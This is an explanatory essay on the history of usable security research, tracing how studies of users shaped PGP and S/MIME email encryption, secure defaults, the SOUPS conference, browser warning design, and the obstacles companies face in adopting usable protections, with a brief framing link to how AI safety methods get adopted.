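# Usable security research: how studies of users made protections adoptable, and whether AI safety methods need the same work

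## Why working protections went unused before 1999

Usable security is the study of how people use, misuse or avoid security protections, and of how to design protections that work for them. It combines computer security with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The field formed in the second half of the 1990s, when a few researchers noticed that a protection could be mathematically sound and free, yet protect almost nobody. The same problem can arise for AI safety methods, which have no effect until companies and programmers use them.

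Email encryption is the clearest case of a working protection going unused. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypts email and files. According to his *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), a second version followed in September 1992, in ten foreign languages and for several kinds of computer. The release led to a three-year US criminal investigation, described by The Independent in *Network*, on the theory that giving the program away amounted to exporting it, but PGP stayed in circulation.

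Few people encrypted their email. On 6 December 1996, when tens of millions of people were online, McBurnett (1996) counted 34,671 PGP keys on public servers in *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*. Many users never registered their keys on these servers, so the total was higher. In the early summer of 2000, the Pew Research Center's *Trust and privacy online* found that 9% of American internet users had ever encrypted an email. The National Research Council's expert committee report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), ranked cryptography in general among the least used of all the technical safeguards available.

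### What Alice must do to write to Bob

Cryptographers explain their systems using two invented characters, Alice and Bob. *Alice & Bob*, by DuPont and Cattapan, traces the pair to a 1978 paper by Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a message that nobody else can read. With traditional encryption, they must first find a safe way to share a single secret key. Public-key cryptography, which dates from the mid-1970s, removes the need to share a secret key. Bob's software generates two matching keys, called a key pair. He publishes the public key and keeps the private key to himself. Alice encrypts her message with Bob's public key, and only his private key can decrypt it. In theory someone could work out the private key from the public one, but in a well-designed system the computation would take too long to be worth trying.

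Public-key encryption is slower than traditional encryption, so PGP combines the two in what Stanford University's *Pretty Good Privacy (PGP)* (2004) calls a hybrid system. PGP encrypts the message with a one-time secret key, encrypts that short key with the recipient's public key, and sends the encrypted message and key together.

A key pair can also produce a signature. Alice's software computes a digest of her message (a short string that changes if the message changes) and encrypts it with her private key. Bob's software decrypts the digest with Alice's public key and compares it with one computed from the message he received. If the two match, whoever signed the message had Alice's private key, and nobody has altered the text since. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman presented both uses in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. Alice needs no courier to deliver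 a key, and anyone can check her signature without being able to forge it.

An impostor could make a public key and publish it under Bob's name. If Alice uses that key, the impostor can read her message, and better mathematics does not prevent this. The usual remedy is a certificate, a statement that a public key belongs to a named person or website, signed by someone Alice already trusts. Under Privacy-Enhanced Mail (PEM), an encrypted email standard slightly older than PGP, organisations called certificate authorities signed the certificates. In PGP, users signed one another's keys instead. For each key in her collection, Alice tells the program how far she trusts the owner to vouch for other people's keys: unknown, untrusted, marginally trusted or completely trusted. She also sets how many signatures from owners she trusts a new key must carry before PGP accepts it.

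Even people who installed PGP mostly did not get others to sign their keys. By McBurnett's figures, only about a third of the keys on the public servers in January 1996 carried a signature from any other key. A stranger who downloaded one of the rest had no signature to help confirm whose key it was.

The web used the same techniques but gave the work to website operators instead of users. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, began with a protocol called SSL, which the browser company Netscape created at about the same time as PGP, according to the security firm F-Secure. When Alice reads her mail on a website that uses HTTPS, the site sends her browser a certificate for its address. The browser checks the certificate's signature against a built-in list of certificate authorities, and the two machines then agree on a key for the session. Alice does nothing unless the check fails, in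 which case the browser shows her a warning. The site's operator has to obtain the certificate, install it and replace it before it expires.

In the Pew Research Center survey, 48% of internet users had bought something online with a credit card, but only 9% had ever encrypted an email. Many of the purchases presumably ran over HTTPS, so many people who had never deliberately encrypted a message had probably used encryption without noticing.

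Phishing bypasses these protections by tricking someone into giving a password or access to an impostor. Alice receives an email that appears to come from her mail provider, follows the link to a copy of the provider's sign-in page, and types her password. HTTPS may not help her, because the impostor can hold a valid certificate for the fake site's address. Alice still has to notice that the address is wrong.

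To send one private message, Alice has to install a program, generate a key pair, keep the private key secret, find Bob's public key, judge whether it is really his, and remember to encrypt. Bob must already have done most of this too.

### Protection that is off until someone turns it on

The last item on Alice's list, remembering to encrypt, depends on a choice the software's maker has already made. A protection can be opt-in, meaning it is off unless someone turns it on, or a secure default, meaning it is on unless someone turns it off. The National Research Council illustrated the difference with a telephone that can encrypt calls. The manufacturer can make it encrypt whenever the other party has a compatible phone, or only when the caller takes some action first. The council's committee wrote that all experience suggested callers would make far fewer secure calls with the second design.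 It gave no figures, but mentioned that users of the STU-III, a secure telephone of the time, seemed tempted to leave it in its nonsecure mode more often than not. The committee's list of weak defaults also included email programs in which the sender must select encryption for each message.

The committee was discussing telephones because the United States then restricted the export of strong encryption, and one option was to let companies export it freely as long as the product shipped with encryption off or weak. Users abroad could have turned it on, but police and intelligence agencies would still have benefited, because many people, including criminals and foreign officials, use products as they come out of the box. The committee analysed this option without endorsing it. It expected organisations with security staff to reset the defaults, so the policy would mainly have affected ordinary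 retail customers. The committee would have had little reason to consider the option unless it believed that most of those customers never change a setting.

### Whose fault the failures were

Security professionals commonly blamed users when protections went unused. At a conference in early 1999, Treese said in *Panel: Security and the User* that the field took it as an axiom that users are the weakest link, yet most security work dealt with technology. Adams and Sasse, in *Users Are Not The Enemy*, reported a consensus that most users were careless and unmotivated. If users are the problem, the natural remedy is to teach them the rules and enforce them.

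This view was partly right. People did choose short, easily guessed passwords, and the National Research Council noted that even criminals who suspected a wiretap still discussed their crimes over the phone. Relying on this view had also worked tolerably well in the organizations where computer security developed. Armed forces select and train people to follow procedures exactly, however onerous, and a company can at least discipline its staff. But as Treese pointed out, the people who had begun to shop and bank over the internet were not employees, and there was no way to enforce a policy on them.

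The opposite view was already more than twenty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial by two MIT computer scientists, listed eight principles for designing protections. One of them, "psychological acceptability", has two parts. The interface should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly. The mechanism should also match the user's own idea of what needs protecting, because users who have to translate that idea into a very different language will make errors. For example, Alice thinks "only Bob should read this", but PGP requires her to express this in terms of keys, signatures and degrees of trust.

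Another of the eight principles, "fail-safe defaults", holds that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that people soon complain when a system wrongly refuses them access, but may never notice when it wrongly allows access. Alice may likewise never notice that she forgot to encrypt an email, because it arrives just as well as an encrypted one.

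In 1996, Mary Ellen Zurko and Richard Simon, two researchers at The Open Group Research Institute, complained that security engineers had taken up most of these principles but neglected the one about users. Their paper, *User-Centered Security*, used its title as the name for security models, mechanisms and software "that have usability as a primary motivation or goal". They wrote that secure systems had a rich tradition of "indifference to the user", and they included programmers and administrators among the users whom designers had ignored. They attributed the indifference partly to the field's military origins, where training reduced the pressure on designers, and partly to a preference for mathematical rigour over ease of use.

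File permissions are one example. On the Unix operating system, users set the default access for new files once per session. Someone who works on public files in the morning and private ones in the afternoon will probably forget to change the default, leaving the private files readable by others. Two other systems, Multics and VMS, set the default by folder, so a file created in a private folder was private from the start. Telling Unix users to be more careful might have reduced these mistakes, but folder defaults meant users didn't have to remember to change the setting.

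Zurko and Simon found only two published studies since 1985 that had applied ordinary usability methods to secure systems. In one, William Mosteller and James Ballas logged the error messages that users of a secure system received, and found that the pattern of errors did not change as people gained experience. In the other, Clare-Marie Karat tested mock-ups of a security application on users, revised the design, tested again, and met the product's usability target. Both results favour changing the system over changing the person, but the evidence is thin. Each study looked at a single product, and users who don't improve with experience might still improve with instruction. Zurko and Simon concluded only that security software seemed no harder to improve than other software.

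Their own attempt shows that intending to make a protection usable was not enough. Their prototype let people control access to web documents by writing rules, which the researchers expected to be closer to how people state a policy. The rules were flexible, but the forms for entering them were awkward. The prototype also gave no overview of which rules applied to a given document, so a user could add a rule without being able to tell what it would do.

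They also assessed the email programs, and judged that PEM had failed to spread because of usability problems with its certificate authorities. PGP had fixed that by letting each user decide whom to trust, but they thought casual users were unlikely to manage their keys safely. This was an expert opinion, which nobody tested by giving PGP to a group of ordinary people until a study in 1999. By then Zurko was presenting the disagreement to security engineers as a clash of cultures. Zurko's slides for *User-Centered Security*, from the same conference as Treese's panel, quoted a "User's Bill of Rights" by Karat, under which, when something goes wrong, "the system is the problem, not the user".

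### Four ways to change a protection that already exists

If the system is the problem, someone has to change it. Follow-on work is research on making an existing protection usable and deployable. Since the 1990s it has taken four forms, and Alice's trouble with Bob's key can illustrate all of them.

- Explaining the decision better. The program tells Alice in plain words that nobody has confirmed that this key is Bob's, and what could happen if it is not. She still decides.
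- Automating the decision. The program finds Bob's key and checks the signatures on it, much as a browser checks a certificate.
- Choosing a default. The program encrypts every message it can, and Alice has to act if she wants to send one in the clear.
- Removing the decision altogether. The mail system has no unencrypted mode, so there is no setting to get wrong.

A better explanation takes the least work of these, since one designer can rewrite one screen, but it also leaves Alice with the most to decide. With automation, she no longer has to judge Bob's key, but she depends on whoever wrote the software and whoever runs the directory of keys. Setting a default or removing a decision requires control over a product that people already use, and a company with that control can act without reading any studies.

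The National Research Council named poor usability as one of many barriers to encryption. Others were cost, slow performance, patents, incompatible products, uncertainty about government policy, and the fact that a secure telephone is of little use to someone whose friends do not have one. Most people's calls and emails were also of no interest to an eavesdropper, so doing without encryption was often reasonable. Any of these conditions could change without anyone studying users, so the spread of a protection after researchers studied it is weak evidence that the research caused people to adopt it.

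Counts of published PGP keys can overstate growth in the use of encryption. McBurnett's 1997 edition of *PGP Web of Trust Statistics* counted 57,582 keys in December 1997, and a note added later put the figure for December 1998 at 493,923. The 1997 count left out the new type of key that came with PGP 5.0, while 401,356 of the keys in the later count were of a new type. Keys of the old type grew from 57,582 to 92,567. McBurnett attributed the apparent ninefold increase to better software for distributing keys, but software that makes keys easier to publish will raise the count whether or not anyone encrypts more mail. Any growth also came before the 1999 study of PGP, so the study cannot have caused it.

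## Email encryption and the PGP studies, 1999 to 2022

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) observed ordinary email users trying to send a secret with PGP. They chose version 5.0 because its interface looked good by the usual standards. It had labelled buttons, icons and menus, and its makers advertised it as making cryptography accessible to novices. Whitten and Tygar hypothesized that the design methods behind a good word processor are not enough for security software. If they were right, novices would struggle even with PGP 5.0.

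### A definition of usable security software

Whitten and Tygar first defined success. By their definition, security software is usable if its intended users:

1. reliably become aware of the security tasks they need to perform;
2. can figure out how to perform those tasks;
3. do not make dangerous errors; and
4. are comfortable enough with the interface to continue using it.

The third condition matters more for security software than for most other software. A user can usually restore a paragraph deleted by mistake but can't undo emailing a secret unencrypted. Whitten and Tygar named five properties of security that make the conditions hard to meet.

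- The unmotivated user. People sit down to send email, not to manage their security, so they put off learning about it or assume that it is working.
- Abstraction. Security depends on abstract rules about who may read what. Programmers write such rules all the time, but many other people find them alien.
- Lack of feedback. The state of a security system is hard to sum up on a screen, and software can't catch many mistakes, because only the user knows what she really wanted.
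- The barn door. Once a secret has lain unprotected, even for a short time, nobody can be sure that an attacker has not read it.
- The weakest link. An attacker needs only one mistake, so users cannot safely learn by random exploration, as they might with a spreadsheet.

Before testing any users, Whitten and Tygar did a cognitive walkthrough of PGP 5.0, going through the program themselves and trying to think as a novice would at each step. They found several problems. For example, PGP displayed the same question, "Do you really want to delete these items?", for public and private keys. A user can download a public key again, but if she deletes her only copy of a private key, she can never again read the messages encrypted for it. PGP also reminded users to back up their keys somewhere other than the main hard drive, but then offered its own folder as the default location.

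### Twelve people and 90 minutes

The twelve participants were experienced email users aged 20 to 49 who had attended college. None could describe the difference between public-key and private-key cryptography. Whitten and Tygar asked each of them to play the coordinator of a political campaign and send the candidate's proposed itinerary, which was secret, to five team members in a signed and encrypted email.

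A participant had to generate a key pair, make her public key available to the team, get the five members' public keys from a public server, type the message, sign it with her private key, encrypt it with the five public keys, and send it. She had 90 minutes, the manuals, and a short lesson in the email program, but not in PGP.

The experimenter played the other team members by email. If participants sent the secret unencrypted, the "campaign manager" stressed the importance of encryption and asked for an encrypted test message. If they used the wrong key, a team member replied that they could not open the message. One member had an older type of key, so a single message encrypted for all five people set off a compatibility warning. Anyone who completed the task received an encrypted reply to decrypt.

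Four of the twelve participants managed to send the team a correctly encrypted message. Three sent the secret unencrypted while they were exploring the program. Two noticed immediately, but the third, who never worked out how to encrypt anything, seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted the message in the background.

The other eleven worked out how to encrypt, but seven of them used only their own public keys. Two of the seven corrected the mistake in time, after fairly explicit hints from the experimenter. Another participant generated a key pair for each team member and encrypted the message with those keys. Eight participants fetched the team's real keys from the server, and three of them wondered aloud whether to trust the keys. None of the three used the ratings PGP provides for this purpose.

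The everyday meaning of "key" helps explain why seven people used their own. A house key both locks and unlocks the door, so someone who thinks of encryption as locking will naturally lock a message with the key she has just made. But if Alice encrypts a message to Bob this way, he can't read it, because he doesn't have her private key. Bob's public key is more like an open padlock that he hands out to anyone who asks, while he keeps the only key that opens it.

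PGP 5.0 showed the public and private keys as a single icon. Several participants hesitated to publish their public key because they feared they would send out the private one with it. Whitten and Tygar had predicted this kind of confusion in their walkthrough, and suggested separate icons for the two keys, drawn to fit together like puzzle pieces.

With only twelve participants, four successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The instructions told participants to encrypt, which made the test easier than ordinary use and meant it could not show whether they would have thought of encrypting themselves. In another respect the test was harder than ordinary use, because it covered only the first 90 minutes with an unfamiliar program.

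The result is strong evidence that PGP 5.0 did not suit novices. It is weaker evidence for the broader hypothesis that security needs its own design principles, because Whitten and Tygar tested only one program, without a comparison. Ordinary usability testing had worked well enough for Karat's security application ten years earlier.

### Taking the keys out of the user's hands

Whitten and Tygar planned to teach users better by reducing the ideas behind PGP to a minimum and conveying them through more accurate metaphors and well-timed guidance. Garfinkel's MIT doctoral thesis, *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems* (2005), proposed changing the underlying design instead. His method for email was key continuity management, a phrase he credits to Peter Gutmann. Alice's email program sends her public key with her messages. Bob's program accepts the first key that arrives from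 her address, remembers it, and alerts him if a later message comes with a different one. Neither has to look for keys or judge the signatures on them.

Garfinkel and Robert Miller tested this on 43 people in "Johnny 2", a study they presented in 2005 at the first Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security. They built their system on S/MIME, a certificate-based standard that many email programs already supported. According to Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Usability Study of Key Management in Secure Email*, automating the keys made the system significantly more usable but also "a little too transparent", which led to confusion and mistakes.

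Key continuity also gives up some security. An impostor who writes first under Alice's name gets his key accepted. *Securing Email* (Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, reports a common criticism that users of such schemes can't tell whether a key changed because of an attack or for a legitimate reason, such as Alice buying a new computer.

PGP's makers also turned to automation. By version 9, a wizard created the key pair, and background software encrypted outgoing mail when it could and decrypted incoming mail. *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, 2006) tested this version on six novices. All six could decrypt, because it required no action, but none managed to encrypt. While they were writing a message, PGP did not show whether it would be encrypted. It confirmed encryption only after sending, and displayed nothing if the message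 had gone out unencrypted. Participants kept clicking the S/MIME buttons in their email program, which were unrelated to PGP.

Automatic decryption also created a new weakness. Sheng and colleagues sent fake messages that looked as though PGP had decrypted them, and two of five participants could not identify the legitimate ones. This was a pilot with only six people, so it provides little evidence of how often such mistakes would happen. But the lack of an indicator to distinguish real decrypted messages from fakes was a clear defect in the program, and it violates Whitten and Tygar's third condition.

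### Does hiding the encryption confuse people?

In 2013, "Confused Johnny", a study led by Scott Ruoti at Brigham Young University, reported what looked like a general drawback of automation. It compared two tools. Private WebMail (Pwm) worked inside Gmail and handled keys and encryption automatically. The other tool, a separate desktop program, showed people the scrambled text and had them paste it into an email themselves. People who did the pasting made fewer mistakes and scored better on a quiz about what the tool did. Some Pwm users were reluctant to trust it because the encryption happened out of sight.

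The two tools differed in much more than the visibility of the encryption, so in early 2015 the group ran an experiment with two versions of Pwm that differed in little else (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015, *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*). In the automatic version, one button encrypted and sent the message. In the manual version, the first click encrypted the message and displayed the scrambled text, and a second click sent it. Both versions had short tutorials, a distinctive colour scheme, and a deliberate pause of 1.5 seconds per recipient, during which the screen showed whom Pwm was encrypting the message for.

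Of the 51 participants, 27 used the automatic version and 24 used the manual one. On the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100, the automatic version scored 79.1 and the manual one 81.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked who could read an encrypted message, 85% of the automatic group and 83% of the manual group answered correctly. Participants sent sensitive information unencrypted in only 6 of 306 tasks, with no meaningful difference between the versions.

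This undermines the 2013 finding but does not quite refute it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a usability gap of more than ten points, but the researchers calculated that detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in understanding or mistakes would have taken 774 participants. The most likely explanation is that people need some sign that encryption has happened, and that a pause and a line of text can work as well as a screen of scrambled characters.

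Two people sent sensitive information without ever starting Pwm, and a third reloaded Gmail and forgot to start it again, so three of the six mistakes were unrelated to how visible the encryption was. Even in the "automatic" version, users had to switch encryption on for each message.

PGP was still harder to use than these prototypes. In September 2015, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, tested Mailvelope, a well-reviewed browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. They recruited ten pairs of friends, put them in separate rooms, and asked one of each pair to email the other encrypted information for a tax return. Only one pair succeeded, taking the full 45 minutes allowed, and one of them had already learned about public-key cryptography.

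Seven pairs, including the successful one, at some point encrypted a message with the sender's own public key, as seven people had in 1999. One participant sent his friend his private key and its password. One participant told the researchers, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Mailvelope scored 34.5 on the usability scale.

The group's 2018 experiment, with 47 pairs, compared three tools that shared an interface and differed only in where the keys came from. In the first, the sender chose a password and passed it on through another channel. In the second, each user's software created a key pair and uploaded the public key to a directory. In the third, a server derived everyone's keys from their email addresses.

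People rated all three tools favourably, the server-based one highest and the password-based one lowest. The server's operator can produce anyone's private key, but many participants still preferred the server after they understood that the directory protected against more kinds of attack. The server let them write to someone immediately, without waiting for that person to create a key.

### What 81 million emails showed

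By 2018, then, researchers could build encrypted email that students could use on the first try in the laboratory. To measure use outside it, Stransky, Wiese and colleagues (2022), in *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, analysed 27 years of email at a large university, covering 37,089 users and 81,612,595 messages. Only 0.06% of the messages, about 49,000, were encrypted, and 5.46% of users had ever used S/MIME or PGP for any purpose. Users were six times as likely to use S/MIME as PGP, even though most of the famous studies were about PGP.

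These records come from one university and cannot represent all email, but they show what people did over decades, whereas earlier evidence came mostly from surveys and laboratory sessions. The review by Clark and colleagues had similarly concluded that, after nearly 20 years, academic work on managing keys for ordinary users had made "little impact on deployed software".

There were some exceptions. Starting in 2016, developers of several PGP programs made them accept a correspondent's first key automatically, much as Garfinkel and Miller had done. In 2017, Google began offering organisations a service that encrypts mail with S/MIME on the user's behalf. Garfinkel and others had published this idea years before, though the review does not show that Google took it from them. The service is not end-to-end encryption, since Google holds the keys.

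### Why usable tools were not enough

Difficulty of use seems to explain only part of these numbers. The laboratory studies leave little doubt that it kept novices away from PGP. But *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* reports that an average of only 3.36% of emails were encrypted even among the university's S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, and so had completed most of the hard steps.

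Stransky and colleagues attribute the low share largely to continuing trouble with managing keys, and found that people who used several email programs signed and encrypted less. Someone whose private key is only on her office computer can't read encrypted mail on her phone. But the share would also be low if these people saw no reason to encrypt most messages, and the traffic data alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

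Another part of the gap arises because both sender and recipient must adopt encryption. At the university, 2.8% of emails carried a signature, nearly fifty times the share that were encrypted. A sender can sign a message without any preparation by the recipient, but needs the recipient's key to encrypt it. Secure email has done best where one organisation can equip everyone at once. Companies and government departments have used S/MIME internally for years, and IBM's Notes created keys automatically with each new account. Clark and colleagues judge that such products had handled usability reasonably well since the 1990s.

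A messaging app can encrypt messages automatically if its maker controls both ends of the conversation. No single organisation controls email between strangers, and the largest email providers have reasons to leave it readable. They scan messages for spam and malicious software and let users search years of old mail. Both are much harder if the server holds only encrypted text. Webmail adds the problem of where to keep the private key, since people expect to read their mail in any browser.

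The evidence on demand for encrypted email is mixed. The surveys and interviews that Clark and colleagues reviewed found that many people were unconcerned, saw no need for encryption, or did not know what would protect them. In one activist organisation, many members thought routine encryption was paranoid. However, *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) cites user research in which 78% of participants called encrypted email important to them, although more than 60% did not know the tools existed. In the 2015 comparison of the two Pwm versions, all 51 participants wanted to encrypt their sensitive email and 42 wanted to start using the tool, but more than half rejected the idea of encrypting everything.

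These answers probably overstate demand, because saying yes to a researcher takes no effort. Secure webmail services such as ProtonMail and Tutanota handle keys automatically among their own users. When the review appeared, these services reported over a million users, while 3.7 billion people had email accounts.

Clark and colleagues conclude that usability may not be the primary obstacle, and the evidence supports this. Bad interfaces were enough to stop most newcomers, but even with better ones, users still needed correspondents who had keys, a provider willing to give up scanning their mail, and a reason to encrypt it. No large email provider has encrypted everyone's mail end to end by default, so nobody knows how much these obstacles would matter if users did not have to choose encryption themselves.

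### Email encryption in 2026

Four years after the university study, *They Will See Johnny's Message* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) still describes message encryption as rare and cites the same 0.06%. Providers now protect most email by encrypting the connections it travels over, without involving their users. This stops someone listening on the network from reading a message, but each mail server along the way can still read it.

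Park and colleagues investigated whether email is ready for quantum computers, which may one day break the public-key methods it relies on. An eavesdropper could record encrypted mail today and decrypt it later if such computers arrive. Providers have begun to switch their connections to newer methods designed to resist quantum attacks. In September 2026, 33.1% of the domains in their sample could use these methods to receive mail from other servers, and Google ran the mail service for about 87% of those domains.

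Encryption of the messages themselves has moved more slowly. The researchers examined 27 combinations of email program and platform that support PGP's message format, S/MIME or both, and none could create a quantum-resistant key. A user would have to create one with a separate tool, import it, and choose an email program whose underlying cryptographic software accepts it.

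## How usable security became a research field and an industry job, 2003 to 2026

When Whitten and Tygar published their PGP study in 1999, usable security had no conference of its own, and papers on it appeared occasionally at meetings on computer security or human-computer interaction. According to CPS-VO's *Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS 2005)*, researchers first gathered formally at a 2003 workshop during CHI, a large human-computer interaction conference. Participants in a bigger workshop at Rutgers University in July 2004 asked for an event that would review and publish papers. DIMACS (2004), the Rutgers centre that hosted the workshop, lists Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University as chair.

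Cranor had noticed how little anyone knew about making security and privacy tools usable (O'Gara, 2019). In 2004 she founded a laboratory on the subject at Carnegie Mellon, and in July 2005 she chaired the first Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) there. Mary Ellen Zurko, who had named "user-centered security" nine years earlier, chaired the papers committee, which accepted 10 of 39 submissions, according to the symposium's foreword. Simson Garfinkel gave a tutorial on security for people who knew interface design, and Jason Hong gave one on interface design for people who knew security.

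Cranor and Garfinkel also edited *Security and Usability*, which O'Reilly published that year. Cranor, the symposium's founder, came from industry. She had spent seven years at AT&T Labs before moving to Carnegie Mellon in December 2003, according to the book's *Colophon* on Safari Books Online.

*Report on Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS)* (Arshad and Reeder, 2005) described a field whose researchers did not yet know how to judge their work. Eight of the ten talks presented new interfaces, but only four of those interfaces had clearly been evaluated. Most speakers came from human-computer interaction, and few were security researchers. They mostly studied end users rather than the administrators who protect whole networks.

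Over lunch, Reeder asked people how to tell whether SOUPS was succeeding. He listed the quality of submissions, citations, new collaborations and attendance, but not whether anyone would use the protections.

By the measures on the list, SOUPS has mostly done well. Submissions rose to 49 in 2009. SOUPS 2024 reports 156 submissions, and SOUPS 2025 reports 157, of which 30 were accepted. Neither reports attendance. SOUPS became independent in 2016, hosted by the computing association USENIX, and in 2018 it began meeting alongside USENIX's main security conference. That put usability researchers in the same building as the security researchers whom Arshad and Reeder had missed. In 2026 SOUPS moved to Hanover for a year, partly for people who have difficulty travelling to the United States. The same year, two smaller European meetings merged into SCP (2026), a conference in Luxembourg on "sociotechnical"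 security.

Public institutions also took up the subject. In Britain, Angela Sasse, co-author of *Users Are Not The Enemy*, directed the Research Institute for Science of Cyber Security (RISCS) at University College London, according to the title slide of her *Making systems secure and usable*. Cranor served as chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. According to USENIX's *Reflecting on Twenty Years of Usable Privacy and Security*, she also co-founded Wombat Security Technologies, a security training company that Proofpoint later bought.

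### A usability team inside a browser

Companies also hired researchers to work on their own products, and Google Chrome's usable security team is the clearest example. Its leader in 2016, Adrienne Porter Felt, had written her doctoral thesis on whether permission requests in Android and Chrome helped users. She then worked in Google's research group, studying how people reacted to browser warnings. As head of the Chrome team, she was responsible for the warnings, indicators and settings that users saw. Reeder took a similar path from Carnegie Mellon to Google. The bibliography site RankDBLP lists a 2016 SOUPS paper by Reeder, Felt and others on how browsers should indicate a secure connection.

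In a talk that year, Felt said that Chrome's security team had redesigned its interface to follow the field's best practices. The team found much of the standard advice hard to apply in a browser with more than a billion users, where it competed with other constraints and priorities.

Usability experts would want the icon beside a web address to be both accurate and simple, but these aims can conflict. Chrome used to mark a site whose encryption had minor flaws with a yellow triangle, and a site with no encryption at all with a plain page icon. The icons were accurate, but the flawed site looked more dangerous than the unencrypted one. Gorski, Lo Iacono and Smith (2023), in an article on usable security for programmers, quote two members of the Chrome team who decided that it was better not to emphasise the difference between the two. Chrome also tried putting the word "Secure" next to the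 padlock. This was simple, but people could take it to mean that the site was safe from fraud, and Chrome later went back to a padlock alone.

Felt's team had an advantage over university researchers in dealing with such problems because it could change the product and measure what people did next, as it did with Chrome's warnings. It also did not have to persuade another company to adopt the result.

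### What happens in ordinary software companies

Few programmers work next to a team like Felt's. For *How Does Usable Security (Not) End Up in Software Products?* (2022), Gutfleisch, Acar and colleagues interviewed 25 developers, designers and architects about how their companies handled the usability of security features. The interviews totaled 37 hours and covered 23 development settings. The researchers found a few good examples, but many interviewees and their employers were not getting usable security into their products.

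Some interviewees had never heard of usable security or had misconceptions about it, but many of the obstacles had little to do with individual knowledge. Ten interviewees mentioned lack of time, and eight described a rule of "functionality first". Others described pressure from clients or managers, or poor communication between the people responsible for security and those responsible for design. Gutfleisch and colleagues concluded that this context matters especially, including who is pushing for what, whether anyone involved has the right expertise, and how well people work together.

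Twenty-five interviews can't show how common each obstacle is, but they suggest that publishing more findings would not be enough, because even programmers who read SOUPS papers need managers who will give them time to act on the findings.

*Barriers to Usable Security?* (2016), a study of three organisations by Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, had reported similar findings. It starts from the assumption behind the whole field, that people will use a security function more if it is easier to use, and that this will improve overall security. Caputo and colleagues observe that the usual software design and engineering methods give developers little guidance on how to apply this assumption. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that usability can be an afterthought in product development. Three organisations are too few to generalise from, but all three had set out to make usable security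 products.

### Why prototypes stay in the laboratory

Researchers who build their own protections face other problems. *Prototyping Usable Privacy and Security Systems* draws on interviews with twelve people who design and test such systems, from senior PhD candidates to a full professor, including researchers at large technology companies. It identifies nine challenges, among them the high cost of field studies, a shortage of open-source material to build on, and a lack of places to publish new systems.

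Hardware is especially difficult to test. One group wanted to test a phone with a second touchscreen on its back, so it joined two phones together, and the weight made logging in less pleasant. Another built a bracelet to jam hidden microphones, but it was bigger than a normal bracelet. If people dislike such a device, the researcher can't easily tell whether they dislike the idea or the bulk. This is a problem of ecological validity, which is how closely behaviour in a study matches behaviour in ordinary life.

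Security researchers also often deceive their participants, and they can't use the same people again after revealing the deception. They tell people that the study is about something else, such as testing a social networking site, because anyone who knows that it is about passwords will be unusually careful with them.

Some research ideas do reach products. *Prototyping Usable Privacy and Security Systems* credits three academic systems with inspiring the pattern that Android users draw to unlock their phones. One of them, PassPoints, was the subject of the first paper presented at SOUPS in 2005. Google may have borrowed the idea, but it did not adopt the prototype. The two systems are only loosely similar, since PassPoints users click on a sequence of points in a photograph, while Android users draw a line through a grid of dots.

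### Parkin's argument about power

In *When User Needs Meet Power*, Simon Parkin (2025) of Delft University of Technology argues that usability researchers have misunderstood the people they need to persuade. He says they treat usability as something everyone must want, then rely on someone with money and authority, such as a head of security, a manufacturer or a regulator, to provide it. That person will usually have other priorities, and the researchers' advice may be too expensive or conflict with how the business makes money.

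Parkin thinks partly adopting researchers' advice can be as bad as not adopting it at all. When researchers advised companies to stop making passwords expire, some companies only made them expire less often. The decision-maker then considers the problem solved, and users still have to cope with what remains of it.

Parkin proposes that researchers assume from the start that usability will come second, a rule he calls "user second as user-centred". To apply it, he adapts the premortem, an exercise by the psychologist Gary Klein in which a team imagines its project has failed and works out why. Suppose a researcher wants companies to allow ten password attempts instead of three before locking someone out. Parkin's six steps would run roughly as follows.

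1. She tests the current system on users and identifies what should change.
2. She works out which risk the change addresses and what she will not give up. Ten attempts also help an attacker, so she might settle for five, but no fewer.
3. She identifies who could make the change, perhaps the head of security.
4. She assumes that this person has refused, and lists the likely reasons.
5. She chooses a response. She might point out that fewer lockouts mean fewer calls to the helpdesk, wait until the company replaces its login system, or go to a regulator instead.
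6. If the company makes the change, she checks that nobody waters it down later.

If the company won't cooperate at all, the fifth step allows for helping users without it, which Parkin calls "adversarial usability". One of his examples is the password manager, a program that stores a user's passwords. Website owners could easily demand another password because users were the ones who had to remember them all. The owners had little reason to reduce the total, so other companies sold password managers.

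Parkin drew his cases from the past, and he says they do not show that the method can predict anything. He also did not try the method on a live project. His remedy therefore has less support than his diagnosis, which closely fits the accounts of time pressure and "functionality first" that Gutfleisch and colleagues collected.

Working around a powerful company also usually makes a protection opt-in, which brings back the problem that PGP had. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Replication*, repeated other researchers' 2014 survey with 990 members of the American public and 75 security experts. They found that experts' advice on password managers still differed from what ordinary users did. Google or Apple can give all their users a password manager by building it into a browser or phone, but then the work depends on a powerful company again.

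### How far the field can answer him

The field has sometimes addressed business needs. Adams and Sasse's research on passwords grew out of the rising cost of password resets at the telecoms company BT, according to Sasse's slides. A company that pays people to reset passwords has a financial reason to want fewer resets, even if it doesn't care about usability for its own sake.

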